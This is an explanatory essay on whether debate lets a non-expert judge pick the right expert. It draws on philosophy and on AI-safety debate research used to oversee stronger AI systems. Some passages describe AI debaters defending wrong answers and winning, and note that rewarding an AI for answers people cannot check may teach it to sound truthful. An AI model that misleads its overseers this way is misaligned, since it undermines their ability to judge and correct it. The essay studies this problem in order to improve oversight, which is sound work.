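# Can Debate Reveal Which Expert Is Right?

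## What would it mean for a debate to reveal which expert is right?

People without expert training often have to choose between experts who disagree. A jury may hear conflicting testimony from two forensic scientists, or a patient may get opposite advice from two surgeons. One approach is to have the experts debate in front of the person who must decide, in the hope that the better-founded answer will win. Philosophers have asked whether a layperson can learn anything from such a debate, and economists have modelled it as a game between interested parties. Since 2018, computer scientists have also studied debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

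The problem is much older than these fields. In Plato's *Charmides* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Socrates asks whether a layman could tell a real doctor from a pretender, and he concludes that only another doctor could test what the man says. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem a modern form, in which a novice faces two experts who contradict each other. The second expert could expose a pretender, as another doctor could in Socrates's example, but may be the pretender himself.

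### Two engineers and a bridge

Suppose inspectors find a crack in a main girder of a steel road bridge, and a local official has until Friday to decide whether to close it. Two engineers have studied the same inspection data. Reyes calculates that the crack will stay stable under ordinary traffic for decades, and says the bridge is safe. Holt calculates that every heavy lorry lengthens the crack and that the girder could fail within two years. The official can look at the photographs and check whether a sentence Holt quotes appears in the inspectors' report, but cannot follow either calculation. In this example, the bridge is unsafe.

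The official is the judge, the person (or, in some experiments, the AI system) that must decide which expert is right and cannot check the disputed claims directly. Holt, who defends the correct answer by accurate means, is the honest debater. Reyes, who tries to win while defending an incorrect answer, is the misleading debater. These labels don't depend on what the debaters believe. Reyes may believe every word of the safety case, and Holt may privately think the bridge is fine. An official who could detect sincerity perfectly would therefore still not know whether to close the bridge.

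Experimenters deliberately separate having the right answer from being an honest debater. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, mostly undergraduates from New York University's debate team, to argue over reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories that the judge had not read. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so nobody defended the correct answer out of conviction. About 3 percent of the debaters' later ratings put the question-writers' intended answer on the wrong side of the scale. In at least one debate, the person defending the correct answer decided that a deliberate lie would help, and so had the right answer without being an honest debater. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used one AI model, Claude Opus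 4.5, for both sides of every debate, so the opposing speeches could not both reflect a single belief.

### Debate, discussion and voting

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the rules that much of the later work on AI debate starts from. Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge picks a winner. The game is zero-sum, meaning one debater's gain is the other's loss, so neither has a reason to help the other.

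In an example from Irving and colleagues, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice had used her turn to propose Hawaii instead, she should have lost, even if Hawaii was the best idea, because Bali already beat Alaska. Irving and colleagues grant that debating this way is unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk. They accept it because they are interested in debaters who already bring their best arguments.

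Experts can also discuss a question with the aim of agreeing, instead of each defending a fixed side. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI experts look for the specific point that caused their disagreement, and let either expert adopt the other's answer after each round. Reyes and Holt might discover this way that their whole dispute comes from different estimates of how many heavy lorries cross the bridge each day, which the official can look up. On expert-level test questions, weaker AI judges reached 62.1 percent accuracy with this procedure and 49.2 percent with fixed-side debate. This large gap counts against debate wherever the experts are trying to get the answer right. But Jiang and colleagues assume experts who follow instructions and reason reliably, and they say that a fundamentally dishonest expert would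 leave both procedures similarly vulnerable. Discussion also adds a risk that both experts settle on the wrong answer and the judge, hearing no objection, accepts it, as could easily happen if Reyes were Holt's boss.

An official can hold a vote without any exchange of arguments, by asking eleven engineers and going with the majority. Voting and debate are easy to confuse in research on AI, where "multi-agent debate" usually means a cooperative exchange among several models. *Debate or Vote* (2025) describes such exchanges as typically ending in a majority vote. As Goldman pointed out, votes are useful evidence only if the voters are at least partly independent. Eight engineers who repeat whatever Reyes taught them add no evidence beyond Reyes's own opinion. Grundmann, in an essay also titled *Experts*, nevertheless thinks that agreement among scientists is a far better guide for laypeople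 than anyone's performance in argument. He may be right, but an official with two engineers and a Friday deadline may be unable to poll the profession.

### Four meanings of "reliable"

To say that debate reliably reveals which expert is right could mean that the judge does better with debate than without it, or better than with a single adviser. It could also mean that honesty is the winning strategy for the debaters, or that the judge is nearly always right. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

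The easiest test for debate is whether it leads to better decisions than no debate. Suppose an official must settle a hundred disputes like the one over the bridge. If the official hears only that one expert says "safe" and the other says "unsafe", guessing will get about 50 of them right. If debates raise that number to 60, they have helped, but the official still gets 40 wrong.

Carro and colleagues observed something close to this when they asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics before and after a debate. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. It started below 50 percent partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false general belief, for instance that supersonic aircraft have never existed. Debate corrected some judgments but left more than four in ten wrong.

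Even a real gain over guessing does not show that the opponent contributed anything, since the official might have learned as much from one engineer alone. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced a condition called "consultancy", in which one expert argues for one answer, the judge asks questions, and nobody contradicts the expert. In the standard design, the expert has to defend the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues also doubled the expert's length limits so that the judge could receive as much argument and quotation in each round as from two debaters.

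The official in the earlier example is right 50 times in 100 alone and 60 times after a debate. If consulting a single engineer would have raised the figure to 65, debate beats guessing but does worse than the cheaper alternative. This pattern is plausible. When Michael and colleagues used the AI model GPT-4 in place of human experts, judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after sessions with a single adviser. Both figures are far above chance, and the difference is too small to support a conclusion. With human experts, the opponent did help, as judges were right 84 percent of the time after debates and 74 percent after sessions with a single adviser.

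*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compares human judges' accuracy on questions of the same kind under three conditions. Judges scored 60 percent with no expert, 78 percent with a single AI adviser, and 88 percent when they judged AI debates. Accuracy was highest with debate, but nearly two thirds of the total improvement came with the first expert. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a single adviser brought no improvement: accuracy was 51.25 percent without the adviser and 48.75 percent with one.

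How hard it is to beat a single adviser depends on how often the adviser is wrong, which experimenters usually set at half the time. Michael and colleagues defend this rate as a worst case, because rewarding an AI system for answers that people cannot check may teach it to sound truthful, and a fair test should include such an adviser. But the choice of rate greatly affects the result. In their human sessions, advisers with the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. Together with the overall score of 74 percent, this implies that judges were right in roughly 88 percent of the sessions where the adviser had the right answer. If the adviser were instead right nine times in ten, the same two rates would give the judge an accuracy of about 85 percent, which is level with debate.

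For this reason, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a single-adviser comparison in which no one is forced to argue for a false answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one AI model's answer is already in this situation. That person seldom knows the model's error rate.

### When honesty wins

The claim that honesty is the winning strategy is about the debaters' incentives. Suppose Reyes and Holt can each choose to argue accurately for the right answer or to defend the wrong one, either with doctored calculations or by attacking the other engineer's past mistakes. The table gives invented figures for Reyes's chance of winning; Holt wins otherwise.

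| | Holt argues accurately | Holt doctors the figures | Holt attacks Reyes's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reyes argues accurately** | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| **Reyes doctors the figures** | 40% | 50% | 30% |
| **Reyes attacks Holt's record** | 45% | 70% | 50% |

A strategy is dominant if it is best whatever the opponent does. Accuracy is not dominant in this table, because against an opponent with doctored figures a personal attack wins 70 percent of the time and accuracy only 60. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no debater would gain by being the only one to switch. Two accurate engineers are in equilibrium because each wins half the time, and either would win only 40 or 45 percent of the time after switching. If the official refused to listen to personal attacks, leaving only accuracy and doctored figures, accuracy would become dominant.

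If both engineers settle into the equilibrium, both recommend the correct answer, so the official cannot choose wrongly. But if a client or an experimenter makes Reyes defend the wrong answer, the official may face accurate argument on one side and doctored figures on the other, and will then choose wrongly four times in ten. A slight advantage for the truth can be enough to make experts honest when they choose their own answers and learn from many contests, but it is a weak basis for judging a single contest between experts who will not change their answers.

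Irving and colleagues rely on the more favourable situation. They would train AI systems on many debates and then use the systems' answers without holding a debate each time. They hope that in every equilibrium both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. This depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, set a stricter standard. They require that the honest side, with limited computation, be likely to win against every possible strategy, including those of an opponent with unlimited computing power. Such a guarantee holds whether or not the opponent reaches an equilibrium.

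High accuracy in an experiment does not establish either property. Michael and colleagues warn that their 84 percent accuracy may be partly due to debaters defending the wrong answer who gave up too easily or never found a lie that would have worked. But in 46 percent of the debates that ended in a wrong judgment, the debater defending the correct answer had failed to make good use of important evidence. If both sides debated better, accuracy could rise or fall.

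### Right nearly always

This is the meaning that matters to the official, and it is the most demanding one. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) include it in their definition of success, which requires every equilibrium to lead to correct answers on almost all questions. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) sketch the argument a developer would need in order to trust an AI research assistant trained through debate. The developer would have to show that training came close to an equilibrium, that errors at such an equilibrium stay below some small fraction, and that this fraction does not rise once the system is in use. Even then, somebody has to show that errors at that rate cannot do unacceptable harm, which does not depend on how well anyone argues. One mistake in a hundred might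 be acceptable when deciding which bridges to repaint first, but intolerable when deciding which to keep open.

The human results look weaker by this measure. Judges in the study by Michael and colleagues missed about one answer in six. Some of these errors came from the questions, since the researchers estimate that arguable or faulty ones would limit even a fully informed judge to about 92.5 percent accuracy. An official who acted only when one side seemed clearly right would still make mistakes, because judges who were at least 95 percent confident after a human debate were correct 88 percent of the time.

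## Why might the truth have an advantage in argument?

An official who can't check either engineer's calculations learns something from their debate only if being right makes an engineer more likely to win. If the better speaker wins regardless of who is right, trusting the winner is no more reliable than tossing a coin. Many writers since antiquity have thought that being right helps. They give different reasons, and most of them attach conditions that an official with a Friday deadline may not be able to meet.

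### From Aristotle to Mill

Aristotle, in *Rhetoric*, holds that true things are practically always easier to prove and easier to believe than their opposites. He thinks people have enough natural instinct for the truth that they usually reach it. He therefore blames judges' wrong decisions on speakers who had the truth on their side but argued for it badly. He recommends learning to argue both sides of a question, because someone who knows how to build an unfair argument also knows how to answer one.

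Aristotle did not expect this to work with every audience. He said that some people cannot be taught and that untrained listeners lose track of long chains of reasoning. He also thought it mattered whether the judges had something at stake. Citizens in an assembly decide about their own vital interests and guard against irrelevant talk, while jurors decide other people's affairs and tend to listen for their own satisfaction and give in to the speakers. He therefore approved of courts, such as the Areopagus in Athens, that made speakers keep to the point.

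The most famous statement of confidence in the truth comes from an argument against censorship. As Solomon recounts in *History Speaks*, the poet John Milton appealed to the English Parliament in 1644 to reconsider a 1643 law that required licences for printing. In *The Areopagitica*, Milton pictures Truth and Falsehood as wrestlers and asks who ever saw Truth lose "in a free and open encounter". He thinks refuting a false opinion suppresses it more surely than banning it does. But he gives no reason why the truth should win, and his condition makes the claim hard to test, since a believer can explain any defeat by saying the encounter was not free or open. He may also be right about censorship without being right about debate. It would be foolish to let Reyes speak and silence Holt, but an official who hears both won't necessarily believe Holt.

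Mill argues in *On Liberty* (1859) that truth has an advantage because people can correct their mistakes through discussion and experience, so wrong opinions "gradually yield to fact and argument". He thinks this happens even though ninety-nine people in a hundred are incapable of judging any matter that is not self-evident. In his view, we have most reason to trust the beliefs that everyone has had a standing invitation to disprove.

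This process needs many critics and a lot of time. In *On Liberty*, Mill calls the saying that truth always triumphs over persecution a "pleasant falsehood", and points out that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and failed each time. He thinks the real advantage of a true opinion is that people will eventually rediscover it after it is suppressed, and one of these rediscoveries may come when it can survive. He is writing about persecution, so the passage doesn't show that he expected the truth to lose fair arguments. But an advantage that takes centuries to appear doesn't help someone who must decide about a bridge this week.

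Mill's remarks on open argument are more encouraging for the official. He admits that free discussion often makes partisans more stubborn, but says it benefits the calm bystander who has no side. He also thinks very few people can judge well between two positions when only one has an advocate, which is a good reason to hear Holt as well as Reyes. However, he thinks that most often each side has part of the truth. Reyes might be right that cars do the girder no harm and Holt right that lorries do, and an official who only wants to know who won the debate could miss this.

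The blogger Scott Alexander gave the old idea a modern form in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017). He calls logical argument an "asymmetric weapon", meaning one that works better for people who are right. Violence is symmetric, because a punch hurts as much whoever throws it, and he says the same of rhetoric and documentary films. A health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, and a tobacco company can film someone whose cancer came from asbestos. If both hire good film-makers, he expects the films to be equally convincing whatever the facts are. People who rely only on symmetric weapons should win about half the time, by luck.

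Alexander says the truth has this advantage only in ideal conditions, which may never occur. At a minimum, he wants two people who have chosen to talk, respect each other, stick to the subject and accept that they might be wrong. He also wants no audience keeping score. A judged debate has a judge who keeps score and debaters who want to win, so his argument supports a private conversation between Holt and Reyes better than it supports a contest. Even in private, he expects progress to be very slow.

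### What makes a false answer hard to defend

Irving and colleagues claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, and they illustrate this with a game in which two players see a photograph and the judge does not. The photograph shows a cat, as Alice says, but Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice says that the centre of a certain small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob now needs another explanation that fits everything he has said. When he runs out of explanations, Alice uncovers a single pixel that proves her right. Irving and colleagues played this game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie, as long as the players knew how to play.

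Something similar could happen with the bridge. Suppose Holt shows the official two inspection reports, which give the crack's length as 22 millimetres two years ago and 31 millimetres now. Reyes says the earlier inspector must have measured badly. Holt points out that the same inspector measured another crack on the same day, and that its length hasn't changed since. Reyes then has to explain how the inspector got one crack right and the other wrong, while Holt has nothing to explain because the crack did grow.

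Reyes's task is difficult partly because a false account has to fit every fact the official can check, including facts Reyes never considered. Suppose there are ten such facts, and a false account has a 90 percent chance of fitting each one, independently of the others. Its chance of fitting all ten is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. A true account fits all ten if the measurements are correct.

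Holt can also choose where to attack. If one of the ten facts contradicts Reyes, an official who checked a single fact at random would find it only one time in ten. Holt knows the inspection data and can point the official straight to that fact. But this requires an opponent skilled enough to find the contradiction, and Irving and colleagues accept that a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other could not refute.

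They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two programs, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and took turns revealing single bright pixels to a judge, a third program trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The debaters couldn't misreport a pixel, but they could choose pixels that gave a false impression. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits correctly. With six pixels chosen by the debaters, the honest side won 88.9 percent of the time if the liar had to name a false digit before play began, but only 74.4 percent if the liar named no digit and won whenever the judge guessed wrong. With four pixels, the same change reduced the honest side's wins from 85.2 to 59.7 percent. Having to commit to one false digit therefore made lying much harder, even though the liar could pick whichever of the nine worked best.

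Most of the successful lies were claims that another digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this probably happened because the debaters could reveal only bright pixels. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a dark pixel where an 8 would be bright, but the rules did not allow it. Being right is less of an advantage when the rules exclude the evidence that would prove it. The experiment is also weak evidence about persuasion in words, since the debaters' only claim was the name of a digit and the pixels they revealed were genuine.

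Arguing against one's own beliefs may also be a handicap, separate from the handicap of defending a wrong answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports this effect, but also finds that the models' arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality.

### The orator and the cook

The classic argument that the truth has no advantage is in Plato's *Gorgias* (translated by W. R. M. Lamb, 1925). Gorgias, a teacher of rhetoric, boasts that if an orator and a doctor competed before an assembly for the post of physician, the assembly would choose the orator. He also says that he has often talked patients into surgery or medicine after their doctors had failed to. Rhetoric supported the truth in those cases, but it would have worked just as well for a quack. Socrates gets Gorgias to concede that the orator is more convincing than the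 doctor only to people who know nothing about medicine. The official, who knows nothing about cracks in steel, is in the same position as those people.

Later in the dialogue, Plato has Socrates imagine a cook and a doctor competing before an audience of boys to decide which of them understands good and bad food. Socrates says the doctor would starve to death. The cook could win without any eloquence, because he is free to recommend whatever tastes best, while the doctor has to recommend what is healthy. A misleading debater has the same freedom. Reyes can tell the official that there will be no closure, no detour and no repair bill, and Holt can't match that offer without giving up the correct answer. The truth is sometimes more welcome, but a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, and a debater who doesn't care which is right can pick the most appealing.

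Reyes may not need to say anything false. Alexander mentions that tobacco companies paid for accurate research into causes of disease other than smoking, so that people would focus on those instead. Reyes could likewise spend the whole hearing describing cracked girders that really did last for decades. Holt could object that those girders carried lighter traffic, but could not point to anything false that Reyes had said.

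False claims also take less effort to make than to refute. Reyes can say in five seconds that the crack dates from the day the girder was made. To answer, Holt may have to find old photographs and explain what a growing crack looks like under a microscope. Alexander quotes the writer Tim Harford's complaint that a fiddly set of facts is a poor answer to a bold and memorable lie. Mill noticed the same imbalance, estimating in *On Liberty* that on complicated subjects such as politics and morals, three quarters of the arguments for any disputed opinion are rebuttals of whatever seems to favour a different one.

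The evidence is against Harford's further suggestion that refuting a myth can strengthen it. Alexander reports that a second team of researchers failed to find this "backfire effect" and then joined the original team in a larger study, which found that corrections generally do not backfire. Refuting Reyes will take Holt a long time, but it probably won't make the official trust Reyes more.

Goldman and Cox (1996), in *Speech, Truth, and the Free Market for Ideas*, argue that economic theory does not support a more general form of the optimistic view, that people end up with the most true beliefs when speakers compete without regulation. A competitive market is good at supplying what buyers want and will pay for, which need not be the truth. Buyers of information also have an unusual problem, because they may be unable to tell whether a message is true even after receiving it. Someone who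 buys a leaky umbrella finds out the next time it rains, but an official who accepts a bad calculation may not find out until the girder fails. Even experts can miss corrections. Goldman and Cox cite research suggesting that error notices in physics journals do little to stop the errors from spreading. *The Worst Test of Truth* adds that lawmakers seem to agree with them, since the laws on fraud and the sale of securities are based on the assumption that markets are particularly bad at identifying the truth.

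This argument is weaker against formal debate than against a free-for-all. Goldman and Cox themselves contrast the market with an adversarial system such as a court, where, unlike in a market, a jury hears the case and gives a verdict. Money still matters in court, because it buys better lawyers and more of their time. But a court can set rules for what the parties may say and how the jury should decide, so it can at least try to deter falsehoods that would otherwise be easy to tell.

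### Twenty false claims

The optimists and the pessimists are measuring different kinds of effort. Making a false claim is easy, but making one that survives a competent attack is hard. Which kind of effort matters in a debate depends on how the judge picks the winner.

Suppose Holt and Reyes each have 20 minutes. Reyes makes 20 false claims, and Holt needs five minutes to refute each one, so Holt refutes four and the other 16 stand. If the official counts unanswered claims, Reyes wins by 16 to nothing. Giving both engineers an hour wouldn't help, because Reyes would make 60 claims and Holt would refute 12. Holt would do better to spend the 20 minutes making claims instead of refuting them, which would produce a 20–20 tie, but then being right would give Holt no advantage. Competitive debating is somewhat like this, as Irving and colleagues point out, because debaters lose credit for failing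 to respond to all of their opponent's arguments.

Now suppose the official rejects anyone caught in a single falsehood. Reyes loses after five minutes, and the other 19 claims make no difference. But Holt has to make a case too, and honest people make mistakes. If Holt's written report contains 20 claims and each independently has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is about 67 percent (0.98^20). If Reyes finds and proves every mistake, Holt is rejected about 33 percent of the time. The official has then rejected both engineers and still has to decide about the bridge. Holt could reduce the risk to about 10 percent by making only five claims, but the official might lose useful evidence.

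It would be fairer to punish only lies, but the official can't tell them from honest mistakes. Mill observed that people constantly suppress facts and misstate their opponents' views in good faith, so they can rarely be proved morally guilty. Letting debaters withdraw mistaken claims without penalty doesn't solve the problem, because Reyes could withdraw each false claim as soon as Holt exposed it.

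The official could instead tolerate a few errors. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only how many proven falsehoods it takes to lose.

| Falsehoods needed to lose | Time Holt needs to defeat Reyes | Chance that Holt's 20 claims contain that many |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 33% |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 0.7% |

A limit of three seems to work well if Reyes makes 20 false claims. But Reyes would do better to make 19 true claims and one false one, that the crack isn't growing. Holt could refute that claim completely and Reyes would still be well within the limit, because a judge who only counts errors gives a falsehood that could bring down the bridge the same weight as a wrong date.

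Irving and colleagues want judges to follow a different rule, under which a debater wins by showing a flaw in one of the opponent's arguments, however many the opponent has made. Their formal results depend on something like this rule, because it lets a debate follow a single line of disagreement without covering every point. They admit that people may find it unnatural. If Bob makes one moving point and one weaker point, and Alice shows that the weaker one was misleading, the judge may still believe the moving one. The rule also fits badly with arguments that combine many pieces of weak evidence, where losing one piece should not defeat the whole argument. For those, they suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated it.

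The official could get much of the benefit by asking each engineer, before the debate, to list the claims their conclusion requires. An engineer would lose if any listed claim were false, and other mistakes wouldn't count. If Holt's conclusion requires three claims, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 6 percent, and getting the year of the bridge's construction wrong wouldn't make Holt lose. Reyes would have to list the claim that the crack isn't growing, and couldn't switch to a different story after Holt refuted it. In the experiment with digits, that kind of commitment put the liar at a considerable disadvantage.

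Even this rule works only if the official can recognise a refutation. Reyes can always reply that Holt has misread the inspection reports. The official can look up a number printed in a report, but if the dispute is about a step in Holt's calculation, the official has another pair of contradictory claims and no direct way to choose between them.

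## What can a judge who does not know the subject learn from the exchange?

When Reyes and Holt contradict each other about a step in a calculation, the official can't tell who is right by studying the step, but can watch how each engineer deals with the other's objections. Goldman thinks this can be evidence about which of them to believe, and most later philosophical work on the problem starts from his analysis.

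### Two ways to learn from an argument

Goldman divides what experts say into esoteric and exoteric statements. An esoteric statement belongs to the field of expertise, and the novice has no personal knowledge of whether it is true. An exoteric statement lies outside the field, so the novice may be able to check it. Some esoteric statements mean nothing to a novice, as when Holt mentions the "stress intensity factor" at the tip of the crack. Others, such as Holt's claim that the girder could fail within two years, are clear, but the official cannot check them.

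A novice who accepts a conclusion because the argument for it is good has what Goldman calls direct justification. The novice needs good reason to believe the premises and to think that they strongly support the conclusion. The official can read in the inspection reports that the crack has grown by nine millimetres in two years. But whether that much growth endangers the girder is an esoteric question, and Reyes will say that it doesn't. Goldman thinks that even when novices can confirm the evidence, they are usually badly placed to judge what it shows.

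The official can instead draw conclusions about the engineers. Suppose Holt has a reply to every piece of evidence Reyes offers, and Reyes can't reply to Holt's. The official can't tell whether Holt's replies are correct, but Holt may be doing better because Holt knows more about cracked steel. Goldman calls this advantage dialectical superiority, and he calls the support it gives to Holt's conclusion indirect justification. It rests on an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting whatever would best explain what one has observed, in this case the engineers' performance.

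Goldman infers that the expert who performs better has greater expertise, and that the one with greater expertise is more likely to be right. The official can lose confidence at both steps. Suppose the official is 80 percent sure that Holt is the better expert, and the better expert is right in 90 percent of disagreements like this one. The chance that Holt is right is then 74 percent (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Goldman calls dialectical superiority a non-conclusive indicator, and he asks only whether a novice can be justified in trusting one expert more than the other.

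Goldman considers quick, polished answers a much weaker sign of expertise than a pattern of answered and unanswered objections. An expert who answers quickly and smoothly may have thought about the objection before, which would suggest that they know the subject well. But a practised debater or a well-coached witness can give the same impression without the knowledge. In a live debate, however, the judge will see both kinds of evidence at once.

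### How much a good answer is worth

Suppose that experts who are right can answer the most important objection to their view 80 percent of the time, and experts who are wrong can answer it 50 percent of the time. An objection counts as answered if the opponent tries and fails to rebut the reply, which the official can judge without knowing the subject. The official starts with no idea who is right, then sees Holt answer and Reyes fail.

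If Holt is right, the chance of this result is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. If Reyes is right, it is 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 percent. The result is four times as likely if Holt is right. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives the new odds. Even odds become four to one, so the official should now be 80 percent confident in Holt.

Now suppose that coaching enables mistaken experts to answer 75 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.33 (0.8 × 0.25 divided by 0.75 × 0.2), and the official should be only 57 percent confident. The table also includes a case in which coaching works even better. Its last column shows how often the official would be right over many debates by believing the only expert who answered, and tossing a coin when both answered or both failed.

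| Wrong experts who can answer | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the only expert who answered is right | Official's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 80% | 65% |
| 75% | 1.33 | 57% | 52.5% |
| 85% | 0.71 | 41% | 47.5% |

Even without coaching, the official is right only 65 percent of the time overall, because in half the debates both experts answer or both fail, and the official learns nothing. In the bottom row, coached experts defending wrong answers do better than uncoached experts defending right ones, so an official who trusted the better performance would be right less often than by tossing a coin.

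Several exchanges can tell the official more than a single exchange can. If Holt answers three objections and Reyes fails to answer three, and the exchanges are independent, the likelihood ratio without coaching is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, which gives 98 percent confidence. But if stage fright caused all three of Reyes's failures, the official has observed the same thing three times, and 98 percent is far too high.

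All these results depend on how often right experts and wrong experts can each answer, and the official can't learn those figures from the debate itself. Much of the disagreement about Goldman's proposal is over whether a novice could ever know them.

### Coaching and the courts

Lawyers have long worried about this. *Trials & tribulations* quotes the US Supreme Court's remark in 1858 that opposite opinions from professed experts "may be obtained in any amount". *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes a related complaint by Judge Learned Hand in 1901. Hand pointed out that courts need experts because jurors are incompetent in the experts' subject, which also makes them incompetent to choose between the experts.

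Brewer, in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, uses the example of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. If two groups of mathematicians disagreed about whether the proof worked, nobody would ask twelve non-mathematicians to listen to both groups and decide, but American courts do something similar with scientific experts. Brewer argues that judges and jurors who don't understand the aims and methods of science choose between experts by their credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls the resulting decisions "epistemically arbitrary", meaning that the judges and jurors have no adequate reason to think they picked the expert who is right.

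Goldman, following Brewer, says demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for it, as clients did in the time of the sophists and still do in adversarial legal systems. But an honest debater can pay for coaching too. If coaching helped right experts to answer 90 percent of the time and wrong ones 75 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 3, and seeing only Holt answer would justify 75 percent confidence that Holt is right. Exactly one expert would answer in only 30 percent of debates, so the official's overall accuracy would be 57.5 percent. That is still better than the 52.5 percent expected if only wrong experts had coaches.

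### Should the judge ignore the arguments?

Goldman developed his account partly in answer to the philosopher John Hardwig, who described laypeople's trust in experts as blind. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that this trust can still be reasonable, because laypeople can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even if they could never understand those reasons. But Hardwig thinks laypeople should not make up their own minds on matters of expertise. They can raise objections, but only experts can tell whether an objection is good. A layperson may therefore have to accept that an objection fails even though it still seems convincing.

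Hardwig allows laypeople to reject what an expert says if they have evidence that the expert is lying, has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues. They may also follow the better of two experts if they have some way to rank them. If the best experts disagree, he thinks laypeople must either suspend belief or admit that they are choosing on a nonrational basis. This is little help to an official who has to decide by a deadline whether to open or close a bridge.

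Goldman replies that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may still have grounds for thinking they are better than the opponent's. The official can't follow Holt's calculation, but may have noticed that Reyes, who can, found nothing wrong with it. This fits Hardwig's own account of reasonable trust, so he and Goldman disagree mainly about whether a debate can give a novice such evidence.

Grundmann doubts that a debate can show a layperson which expert is right. If doing well just means replying quickly and having something to say, a layperson can see who is doing well, but a quack may do as well as a real expert. If doing well means giving correct replies, it is a good sign of expertise, but only another expert can recognise it. He also argues that once laypeople identify someone as an expert, they should defer to that person and set aside their own reasoning about the subject. Watson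 (2025) likewise argues in *Expert Authority and Objectivity* that the public is not equipped to settle disagreements between experts.

Grundmann's example is a German television debate in January 2019 about whether low levels of nitrogen oxides are harmful. Dieter Köhler, a lung specialist, argued that the legal limit of 40 micrograms per cubic metre had no good scientific basis. He was quick and incisive, and his position appealed to common sense, since smokers inhale far more of these gases without dying within months. His opponent, the epidemiologist Heinz-Erich Wichmann, argued awkwardly and cited numbers and many studies. According to Grundmann, the overwhelming majority of scientific experts agreed with Wichmann, who did research on nitrogen oxides, while Köhler had never done any. Viewers could have learned much of this from Wikipedia.

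This is a single case, which Grundmann picked to illustrate his view, so it can't show how often the better debater is wrong. The advantages he describes are mostly the polish that Goldman warned about. He doesn't report that Köhler answered Wichmann's objections while Wichmann failed to answer Köhler's, so the example gives a judge good reason not to trust fluency but less reason to ignore unanswered objections.

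A third possibility lies between the two that Grundmann considers. A layperson can't tell whether Holt's reply is correct, but can see that Reyes tried to rebut it and gave up. A quack would find it harder to survive questioning by a competent opponent than to impress the official. Reyes giving up is a useful sign only if Reyes is competent and wants to win, and if the official can recognise when it has happened. Reyes could also keep producing technical-sounding rebuttals instead of giving up.

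### Evidence from outside the debate

Goldman lists four sources of evidence that a novice might use besides the arguments: agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of the two experts (including their credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

The value of agreement depends on how the other experts reached their opinions. Suppose an engineer will call an unsafe bridge unsafe 80 percent of the time and a safe bridge unsafe 20 percent of the time. If the engineer calls a bridge unsafe, that opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it takes the official from even odds to 80 percent confidence that the bridge is unsafe. If an equally accurate engineer independently agrees, the combined ratio is 16 and the official can be 94 percent confident.

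Goldman shows what happens when they are not independent. If Holt says the bridge is unsafe and a colleague agrees, the colleague's opinion multiplies the likelihood ratio by

P(colleague agrees, given that Holt is right) ÷ P(colleague agrees, given that Holt is wrong).

A colleague who always repeats what Holt says has a 100 percent chance of agreeing whether Holt is right or wrong, so this fraction is 1 and the official learns nothing. The same is true of a colleague who follows Holt only 40 percent of the time, if that figure doesn't depend on whether Holt is right. But suppose the colleague checks Holt's work, always agrees when it is correct, and catches half the mistakes. The fraction is then 2, the ratio rises from 4 to 8, and the official can be 89 percent confident that Holt is right.

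A minority can therefore outweigh a majority. If three engineers independently say the bridge is unsafe, their combined ratio is 64. If eight engineers say it is safe but all repeat one teacher, their combined ratio is 4 in the other direction. The official should put the odds at 16 to 1 in favour of the three. Goldman thinks novices can often presume that scientists are partly independent, because scientists criticise each other's work. But when the numbers are fairly even, he thinks novices will often have no good reason to side with the larger group.

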